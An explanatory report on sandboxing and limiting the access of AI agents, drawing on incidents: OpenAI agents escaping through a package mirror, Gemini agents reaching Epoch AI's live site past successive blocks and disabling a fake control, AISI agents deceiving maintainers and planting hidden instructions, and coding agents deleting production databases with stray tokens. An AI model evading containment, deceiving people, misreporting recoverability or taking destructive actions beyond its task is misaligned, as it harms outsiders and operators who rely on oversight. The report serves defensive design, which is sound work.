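Putting every package into the image, the template from which a container starts, works well when the tasks are fixed. An engineer can build the image on a connected machine and run the container on a closed network. But it is hard to know in advance what each task needs. If each task needs 30 packages and the engineer has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking each one, about 26 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.99³⁰) will lack at least one. A missing package can make a solvable task impossible, which is why agents turned to the mirror in May. Somebody therefore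 has to try each task in the finished image before the run.

The images also need a store that agents can't write to. If OpenAI's system had fetched the image that agents planted in the mirror's cache in July, the supposedly self-contained template would have contained the agents' code.

With a read-only copy, agents can still install packages during a run, but only from a fixed collection. A separate machine downloads the packages, and an engineer transfers them to the copy. A mirror that fetches packages on request can't be fully read-only, because each new package is added to its cache. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends a private registry of this sort and claims that if an agent compromises it, the agent fails but doesn't escape. The agent can't reach the internet if a firewall also blocks outgoing traffic from the registry, but it may still reach internal systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's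 agents got from the machine underneath the mirror into the company's cloud.

Giving each run its own credential would have made the May notes harder to share, provided the credential was read-only or restricted to that run's files. It would have done little against the July board, because by then agents could create folders without any credential. Separate credentials mainly help staff see which run did what and cancel one run's access without stopping the others. OpenAI had listed poor attribution among the risks its controls were meant to address, but sharing one credential among thousands of agents makes attribution much harder. An experiment with tens of thousands of agents needs an automatic service to issue the credentials, and that service also has to be secure.

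OpenAI now places one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another around the cluster of machines that runs it. If each layer has a 1 per cent chance of containing a gap, and the gaps are independent, both layers will have gaps in one case in 10,000. If half of the gaps come from exceptions that engineers add to both layers, that rises to about one in 200. A mirror is this sort of exception. A second layer wouldn't have stopped the agents in July if it had also allowed the mirror to fetch from the internet, so OpenAI says it is also restricting indirect paths through shared services.

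Unchangeable boundaries address the events of 19 July, when agents with stolen access created new openings in OpenAI's cloud network. The next day, OpenAI introduced controls to prevent anyone in that environment from creating such openings to the internet. Unchangeable boundaries also protect the other remedies, because a firewall is of little use if the agent behind it can edit its rules. They don't affect links that engineers have already approved.

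OpenAI also requires virtual machines for high-risk code. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues for a stronger barrier than containers, because agents can escape containers through flaws in the kernel. But a stronger virtual machine would not have closed the route agents used to reach the internet on 8 July, a day before the first known case in which one took control of the virtual machine around its container.

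OpenAI writes that its response required substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some research workloads were waiting for upgrades. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't separate the cost of the network changes from that of the new monitoring and training. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the changes, so the evidence for how well they work comes from OpenAI.

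For a fixed benchmark such as ExploitGym, the simplest adequate arrangement is probably an image containing all the required software, run on a closed network. Software needs are harder to predict when training on thousands of varied tasks, so a read-only software mirror with no internet connection would suit that better, with a separate credential for each run and a firewall that the mirror can't change.

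### Did the mirror need the internet?

OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, argues that the safest sandbox has no outgoing path, even through a proxy. It suggests Artifactory as one of two programs for hosting a private registry, so it objects to how OpenAI connected the mirror rather than to Artifactory itself. OpenAI replies, in effect, that some workloads needed packages or web pages, and that its controls balanced security and usefulness given the threat as it understood it at the time.

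The criticism is strongest for ExploitGym, because OpenAI knew all 898 tasks before it started the agents and could have supplied their packages in advance. The criticism is weaker for the research environment as a whole, where engineers couldn't predict every package an agent might request. But even a mirror that fetches packages on request doesn't need access to the whole internet. The first page that agents opened on 8 July was a bug tracker, which no package installation requires. A firewall that limited the mirror to package registries would have blocked that request.

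Even with such a limit, traffic can still reach the registries themselves. Between 9 and 13 July, agents stored stolen credentials and files in someone else's account at an outside software storage service. If the mirror's list had included that service, the firewall would have let this traffic through.

OpenAI's original design was not unusual. Hugging Face's timeline, which Willison quotes, describes OpenAI's mirror as one of the sandbox's main permitted connections to the internet. GitLab (2026) finds the same structure in hosted sandboxes and in the machines that automatically build and test code. It also notes that most such allowlists were built to stop data from leaving. People who design a list for that purpose have less reason to consider what happens if a program attacks the permitted service.

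OpenAI can therefore fairly defend the mirror as it stood in April by pointing to what it understood at the time. That defence is weaker for the decision to reconnect the mirror on 6 July, because the company had just found that agents had taken it over.

The replacement could have a similar weakness. High-risk workloads can no longer have direct or transitive internet access, but some may use a service that stores copies of internet content. Other research workloads can get permission to fetch live pages through the same service. If both groups use the same instance, closed sandboxes and the internet again connect to a shared node. OpenAI has put gateways and independent firewalls around its research network, which should limit what an agent could do after taking over the service. Running a separate instance for the high-risk workloads, with no live fetching, would remove the link.

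## Giving agents limited access to the internet

OpenAI can keep live web pages away from its high-risk workloads, but some tests and tasks depend on live pages. For example, an agent needs them to compare today's train fares or summarise this morning's news. Many other tasks need only a few documents or a program, which an operator can supply without connecting the agent to anything live.

### Five levels of access

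An operator can choose among roughly five levels of internet access, from the least exposed to the most.

| Level | What the agent can do | What the test loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | Use what is already in the sandbox | Searches, downloads and anything current | Someone overlooks a link, or the task needs a missing file |
| Frozen copy | Read pages saved on a certain date | Logins, working forms, and pages nobody saved | A route to the live site remains open beside the copy |
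| Recording proxy with approved sites | Fetch live pages from a list of sites | The rest of the web, and most interaction | An approved site fetches pages from sites that aren't on the list |
| Live access with limits on writing | Read almost anything | Accounts, posts, purchases and messages | A site makes a change in response to a request that the filter treats as reading |
| Open access | Whatever a person with a browser could do | Very little | The agent acts on people who never agreed to the test |

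The level that an operator chooses may not be the one the agent gets, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

A frozen copy of the web is a set of saved pages that a server inside the sandbox supplies. Every run gets the same pages, so a change in the scores can't come from a change in the web. The copy works well for reading but badly for searching, because a search can only return pages that somebody saved. Saved pages can also contain working passwords or keys, like the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset. These do no harm while the sandbox is closed, but if it ever connects to outside systems, the agent already has them. Somebody should therefore scan the copy for credentials before the first run.

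A recording proxy fetches a page from the live site the first time an agent asks for it, stores the page, and gives later runs the stored version. The operator doesn't have to predict which pages a task needs, and gets a full record of the requests. But every request for a page not yet stored sends information out of the organisation to the approved site. If all runs use the same store, the proxy is also a shared service with the weaknesses of a package mirror.

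An operator can combine the two by recording a few closely supervised runs, disconnecting the proxy, and using the recorded pages as a frozen copy for the thousands of runs that follow. Later agents will sometimes request a page that is missing from the copy. The harness then needs to return a clear message that the page is unavailable, so that they don't look for it elsewhere.

### What each kind of filter covers

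The middle levels all depend on filters. To open a website by name, a computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connects to that address and sends the site's name inside the connection. An operator can put a filter at each of these steps, and each filter covers a different set of routes.

| Filter | What it covers | What it leaves open |
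|---|---|---|
| On name lookups | Connections that begin with a lookup in the operator's directory | Connections to an address that the agent already has |
| On addresses | Connections to the listed addresses, however the agent learned them | The site's other addresses, including any it gets later |
| On names, checked by a proxy | Requests for the site that pass through the proxy | Traffic that doesn't pass through the proxy, and other sites that fetch the page |

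Filtering by address is also imprecise. A hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address, so an operator who permits one site by address alone may permit the others too.

An allowlist works best when the filters are combined. A firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except traffic to the proxy, which checks each domain name against the list. Only the proxy looks up outside addresses, so the sandbox doesn't need public DNS. The firewall also stops an agent from connecting directly to an address it already knows.

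None of these filters helps with an approved site that fetches pages for its users. Web archives save pages on request, translation sites load the page they translate, and security scanners open suspicious links. When an agent uses one of these services, the proxy receives a request for an approved site and correctly lets it through. The service then fetches a page from a site the operator never approved and returns it to the agent.

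One approved site that can fetch pages from elsewhere is enough to give an agent access to much of the web. Suppose an operator approves 50 sites, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having this feature (an invented figure). The chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With ten sites, it is 18 per cent. A reviewer therefore has to check what each site lets visitors do as well as what it contains. Approving only particular pages on a site, where the task allows it, avoids most of the problem.

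### The copy of Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, agents in a safety experiment kept reaching the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, after the experimenters gave them a copy of the site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events that month, in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data.

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, ran the experiment to see whether agents would break rules when their task was impossible. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that there were ten problems.

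There was no copy of the site at first. On 20 October, about 40 agents (80 according to Punto Informatico) searched the live site for administrator credentials and tried more than 200 times to open the records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, within three hours Epoch had received 487 messages, some under the names of real employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. For 40 agents, the decoy requests average about five per agent per minute.

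Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it reread the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. But the agents still had an internet connection, so in practice they had open access, with only that site redirected to the copy.

On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and reached the live site again. Trajectory Labs added controls one at a time, and each blocked only some of the remaining routes to the site. The original redirect applied to name lookups, so agents could still connect by IP address. Trajectory Labs then blocked the addresses that agents had used, but at least one other address for the site remained open. A proxy then stopped direct connections to Epoch, but one agent got the site's public content through an outside service that reads web pages for its users.

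All of these controls tried to block one site while leaving the rest of the internet open. Anyone who does this has to anticipate every route to the site, including routes through companies they have never heard of. An enforced allowlist containing only the copy would have blocked the second address and the reading service even if nobody knew about either.

From 26 October, Epoch took part in further runs knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy. Trajectory Labs also ran agents with no network, behind a fake control that appeared to be blocking their connection. TecnoAndroid reports that agents switched off this control in all three complete runs. The company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

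Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not verify this independently, as AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) stresses. The uncertainty matters for comparing Google's models with those of other developers, but much less for designing a network, because the gaps in the controls didn't depend on the model.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, since the task was impossible and the prompt pushed the agents to continue. But the protections built into the model's API were on, so OpenAI's preliminary finding that production safeguards greatly reduce attacks may not hold for every model or prompt.

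### Government websites and services that fetch pages

Agents had used outside services to widen their access well before October. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined public records from a service that opens web pages and checks them for security threats. They found about 30,000 scans, made between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents. The evidence is stronger from 6 March 2026, when agents began to use the service for more complex requests.

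The agents also tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico and the statistics site Data USA in late May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues link at least some of the activity to groups of agents that earlier investigations had attributed to OpenAI.

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues' *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. The archive looks safe to approve because most people think of an archive as a place to read old pages. The records show two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and one on Library and Archives Canada. Agents also probed the websites of the White House, several federal departments,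 and agencies in five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in which the agents obtained anything that wasn't already public.

These records show which pages somebody requested through the services, but not the agents' instructions or the design of their sandboxes. The agents mostly looked for public statistics and documents, so they were probably working on research tasks that required finding information on the web.

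The setting of another Australian case is a little clearer. After a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI executive said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if models used the internet in ways they shouldn't. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes this remark from a report on a hearing in the Australian parliament. The remark suggests that the agents were being trained, rather than working for customers or taking a cybersecurity test.

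Agents running public benchmarks have also tried to get past websites' checks meant to keep out automated visitors, according to a volunteer's report in *Incident Investigations*, a collection from Transluce, the research organisation that also published both of Cable's reports. The runs used Grok 4.5 and models from MiniMax and other developers. The report doesn't establish that any of the agents succeeded.

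A research agent that can't get a table of government statistics in the usual way may start testing the live website, and the website's owner then has to work out whether the site is under attack. Operators may overlook this risk because government statistics seem like the safest possible thing to let an agent read.

### Reading without writing

Agents with read-only internet access may still find a way to write. Such access seems a sensible compromise for tasks in which agents must read live pages from almost anywhere but never change anything. OpenAI intended to limit agents to reading for a web-retrieval task in the spring and early summer of 2026, but researchers later found about 18,000 posts from the agents on an obscure German wiki. According to the researchers' account, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents had found a way to write using their permission to read. They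 used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share techniques for getting around their restrictions.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Agent activity on the wiki dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it.

A filter usually distinguishes reading from writing by the type of request, since web standards reserve certain types for requests that shouldn't change anything. Websites don't have to follow this convention, and old or simple ones often don't. The filter is therefore reliable only if every site the agent can reach follows the convention, which the operator can't check on the open web.

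The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites for activity by OpenAI's agents and found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, a day after the first test edits on the German wiki, and Willison guesses that the same agents, or similar ones, made both sets of edits. The traffic included hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikimedia's data service. Even a perfect limit on writing would have allowed those queries, because they only read data, but Wikimedia still had to handle them. An operator who gives agents live access should therefore also cap how many requests they can send to any one site.

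An agent without credentials can still submit many public web forms, because they accept entries from anyone. Agents from Anthropic submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, according to a *New York Times* report that Willison quotes. All were incomplete, and the department didn't process them. If a task requires filling in forms, a practice form on a closed network is safer and lets the operator check the entries.

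### Open access at the AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access in the test it ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. It ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems but not from the rest of the internet. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

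AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks about seven times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to go astray, but its nine runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a platform where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. If that agent had made a different choice early on, the table might look quite different.

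According to AISI's technical report, the agent had searched the web for words related to its exercise and found a real open-source project, which it apparently took to be part of the task. To get its malicious code change accepted, it wrote to both maintainers under invented identities and left hidden instructions for any AI coding tool that might read them. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to back up the denial.

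A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

AISI lists several factors that contributed:

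- The agent pursued its goal persistently and looked for routes that nobody had intended.
- The task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible within the rules.
- Internet access was open. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.
- AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity only afterwards, because nothing was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.
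- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attack. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with safety training.

The missing instruction is the easiest of these to fix, but adding it would probably have solved only part of the problem. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to contact only the systems in its task, the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. The open connection brought real people into the test, whatever the agents intended.

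AISI could have put the tools that agents were likely to download on the virtual machine beforehand, or used a proxy with a list of approved sites. GitHub is an obvious place to download security tools, but the agent also proposed its malicious change there, so AISI would have had to allow downloads from particular projects and block everything else on the site.

Willison was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Internet access used to be the default, but someone will now have to justify it each time.

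### Realistic tests and isolated ones

AISI allowed open access because a capable human attacker would have it. A model that can look up a software flaw and download a suitable tool is more dangerous than the same model working from memory, and a closed test could miss the difference. A developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Agents may also recognise artificial settings, as some did with the copy of Epoch's website. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may attack something it would otherwise leave alone, or behave better than usual because it suspects someone is watching.

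These are good reasons to worry about closed tests, but a tester can't use much of the realism that open access adds. Once an agent starts to deceive a real maintainer, a responsible tester has to end the run and so can't properly measure whether the deception would have succeeded. A colleague who plays the maintainer inside the cyber range can let the attempt run to its end. This takes staff time and is less convincing than a real project with a long public history, but the tester gets a complete measurement and nobody outside has to catch the malware.

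The offline runs at Trajectory Labs support isolation more directly. The company wanted to know whether agents would break restrictions when they couldn't finish their task, and it got an answer in all three complete runs without exposing anyone outside. Three runs against a fake control are a small sample, and they show only that agents were willing to remove a barrier, not how they would fare against a live site's defences. But the company was studying willingness, so live access had added risk without being necessary for the result.

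Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments for such evaluations, even those unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. The company also admits that it should have obtained Epoch's permission first. Its experience is a warning for teams that study honesty or persistence, which may have none of the containment that cybersecurity teams consider routine.

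Physical isolation, where no cable or wireless link connects the test machines to anything outside, goes further than any filter and doesn't depend on a complete list of names and addresses. Its main drawback is the labour, since somebody has to carry in every package, document and update, and carry out the results. These items can still connect the two sides.

How much access a test needs depends on what it measures. The table gives the lowest level that would usually be enough.

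| What the test measures | Lowest level that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw in a given program | No internet |
| Attacking a simulated network | No internet, with tools supplied beforehand |
| Behaviour when a task is impossible | No internet, or a frozen copy |
| Answering questions from published sources | Frozen copy |
| Research on recent events | Recording proxy with approved sites |
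| Finding information anywhere on the current web | Live access with limits on writing |
| Using a particular live service, or testing its defences | Access to that service alone, with the owner's consent |

Only the last three rows need anything live, and none of them needs open access. A team can also do most of its work one level lower and save live runs for a final check, keeping them few enough for a person to watch each one.

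Consent is harder to obtain for open access than for a single site. Epoch agreed to the runs that began on 26 October, but it could consent only for its own systems. The agents could still reach services run by companies that hadn't agreed, including services that fetch pages for their users. A site owner's permission is therefore a reason to add that site to an allowlist and keep the rest of the internet blocked.

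## Giving working agents access close to production

Blocking most of the internet can protect outsiders from an agent under test, but it does less to contain an agent whose job is to change its own company's systems. Companies use such agents to write code, repair servers and install new versions of software. These agents usually need to contact the same hosting service that runs production, so their credentials are the main barrier between them and live data.

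### How agents get more access than they need

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop normally runs under the engineer's account and inherits its permissions. If the engineer can delete a live server, so can the agent, even when its task is to fix a spelling mistake. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which system was real. It erased the live site and a database with years of course data instead of just removing duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He said he had removed the checks himself by letting the agent both write and carry out the changes.

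An agent can also find a credential that nobody meant it to use, because engineers often leave tokens in files so that scripts can run unattended. Sometimes the agent needs no extra permission to reach live data, because development and production share a database. In that case, any test that deletes records deletes live ones.

Agents also gain access through connectors, which let them use outside services such as a mailbox or a cloud provider. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. People tend to add connectors one at a time, without comparing each new one's permissions with those the agent already has.

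### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an agent writes the code. The project was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to production, but the agent could still change the live database. It deleted the database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025).

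The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration containing real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and production. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". According to The Stack, Replit began separating its development and production databases that weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that a test version came out the same month.

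By November 2026, Replit was telling customers that its agent could not modify a production database. For most apps, the agent can still read live data through a *read replica*, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

The agent can still affect production when the user publishes a new version of the app, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has removed a column from a table, publishing can delete that column and its data from production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. But the user has to understand what they are being asked to confirm, because if the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the live data in that table is lost.

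Some older Replit apps continued to share databases for much longer. On Replit's previous infrastructure, anyone who copied an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss. A company that separates databases for new projects therefore also has to find the older projects that still share them.

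Setting names don't show whether two environments are separate. Replit's development and production environments both have a setting called DATABASE_URL, but it holds a different address in each. Replit advises users to compare the addresses and to check the app's stored secrets for other database connections.

### PocketOS and the misplaced token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool.

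The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the live system where engineers try out changes. When a credential didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage attached to a service. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services at Railway, its hosting company, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to delete the production volume.

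The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane had restored a backup that was three months old, because Railway stored newer volume backups in the volume itself. He spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on how the agent deleted the volume, but reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

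Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee told them in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website. Customers therefore had less protection from a program's mistakes than from their own, although a program can make the same mistake much faster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

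Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model generates such an explanation when asked, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Agents can also be wrong about an incident, as Replit's agent was about whether Lemkin could recover his data. The token's permissions and the record of the API call are better evidence.

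### The permission that nobody needed

Crane says every Railway token effectively had full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens with narrower scopes and that this one had the widest available, though he concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious.

A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment. These scopes limit where a token works, but Crane also complains about what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's web addresses has to work in production, so even one restricted to the production environment could have deleted the production database unless it also had a limit on operations. Abdelwahab mentions detailed limits of this kind only for OAuth, a standard way to give an outside app limited access to an account.

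The table lists the permissions and settings that led to the loss, and what would have happened if PocketOS or Railway had removed just one of them.

| Permission or setting | Did any task need it? | Result of removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can run commands | Yes, the staging task | No deletion, but very little work either |
| Agent can read unrelated files | No | No deletion, unless the agent found another copy of the token |
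| Token works in production | Yes, managing live web addresses | No deletion, but the token can't do its job |
| Token can delete volumes | No | No deletion with this token, wherever the agent found it |
| API deletes immediately | No | A deletion that Crane could undo for 48 hours |
| Backups disappear with the volume | No | A deletion, but with a recent copy to restore |

Removing the token's permission to delete volumes would have closed this route without interfering with either task. Keeping the agent away from unrelated files would probably have worked too, but that depends on knowing where every copy of the token is. If a hosting company doesn't offer tokens limited to specific operations, restricting the agent's file access and deleting tokens that no script still uses may be the best protection a customer has.

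### Nine seconds and a human approval

Crane responded quickly, alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. Even someone watching the screen would have had just those nine seconds to understand what was happening and stop it. A colleague might need five minutes to notice a request for approval, read it and answer. In that time, an agent that didn't have to wait could have made 33 such deletions in a row.

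An approval therefore works only if the system holds the request until a person answers. The delay is acceptable when such requests are rare. Two five-minute waits a week would delay the agent by ten minutes. Waiting five minutes before each of 200 routine commands would take almost 17 hours.

Delaying a deletion also gives people time to undo it, without anyone having to approve it beforehand. This works only if somebody notices the loss before the delay ends. For a reservation system, 48 hours is plenty. An archive of old invoices may go unopened for months, so it needs a longer delay or a separate backup.

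### Kiro and the outage at AWS

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Citing four people familiar with the matter, the newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. It also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* compares these claims with Amazon's replies.

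Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured *role* (a named set of permissions), and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

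The Financial Times linked a second outage to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a different part of Amazon.

The dispute over the cause changes little for anyone who sets permissions. In both explanations, the engineer had too much access, and an agent that inherits the engineer's permissions gets the excess too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is a sensible remedy under either explanation.

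The dispute matters more to the question of whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do. But an engineer may hold an unnecessary permission for years without using it, while a stuck agent may try whatever its permissions allow. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's customers, saying that their agents work faster than people and follow instructions less closely. Settling the question would require failure rates for production changes made by agents and by people, and one or two disputed outages are not enough to calculate them.

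### Setting up an agent's access

Each environment needs its own account, and the agent needs a separate identity in each one, so that an agent working in staging logs in with an identity that production doesn't accept. The engineer's production credentials also have to be kept off the machine where the agent runs, or the agent can find them. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production. That restriction would also apply to an agent that inherits their permissions.

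The agent's tokens should be short-lived and allow only the operations the task requires, on a single resource. Short lifetimes help mainly because people forget about old tokens. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he last needed it, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But an agent that needs only nine seconds to act can do so before an hour-long token expires, so the other limits are still necessary.

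Irreversible actions need approval, and something outside the agent has to enforce it. According to Crane, the agent had instructions from both Cursor and PocketOS not to run destructive commands. He argues that the enforcement belongs in the API or the token system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a request. A refusal therefore has to apply to the action itself, whichever tool or token the agent tries next.

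Approval from a second person, on a device that the agent can't control, is safer than the confirmations Crane would accept: a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. An agent can type the name itself, and it can answer the email if it has a connector to the mailbox. A second person's approval is needed for actions such as deleting data, destroying encryption keys, paying money and giving somebody new access.

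Backups belong in a separate account, where the agent's credential can't delete them. By August 2026, Railway offered a continuous record of database changes in a separate storage area. The record helps against a mistake like the one at PocketOS only if the token that deletes the volume can't also delete the storage area. An engineer can check this by making a test backup and trying to delete it with the agent's credential. The engineer should also restore a backup from time to time and record how long it takes. More than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover his data.

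### Reviewing connectors together

Suppose an agent has one connector that reads customers' emails and another that can restart live servers. A stranger's email can then affect a live server, because the agent may follow instructions hidden in the email, an attack called *prompt injection*. The agent has become the intermediate system in a transitive route from the email to the server.

A joint review lists all of an agent's connectors together, with whose text each can bring in and what each can change. Each pairing of a connector that brings in outside text with one that changes something needs checking, so an agent with four of the first kind and three of the second has 12 pairings to check. The review should also cover any tokens the agent can find, since it could use them much as it uses a connector.

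The review should also cover read-only connectors. An agent that reads customer records through a replica can't damage them, but it can copy them into an email if another connector lets it send one.

Railway's MCP server avoids some of the problems in the PocketOS case. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can use, and the server issues short-lived tokens without storing any on disk. Its fixed set of tools may limit what an agent can do through the server, but the PocketOS agent used a token from a file, and connecting an agent to the server doesn't remove old tokens. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

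People often grant connectors broad permissions to save time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. In the ordinary interface tested, "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. In the alternative, ConLeash, every such permission applied only within a stated boundary. The sample is small, but ConLeash's design still limits the agent when the user isn't paying attention.

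### When approvals become automatic

The main objection to requiring approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Users accept 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

In an experiment by Anthropic, the software vendor Hyrax reports, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which determines which commands can run without a prompt, blocked 937 (89 per cent). The share that people blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and says that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

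Fatigue explains only part of this, because even people at the start of a session missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may not have understood what the commands would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run. A useful prompt would describe the effect, such as "permanently deletes the production database and its backups".

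Even with a second reviewer, about 75 per cent of dangerous commands would still get through (0.864²) if each reviewer independently blocked 13.6 per cent. A colleague who gets one clearly worded request a week may do much better, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

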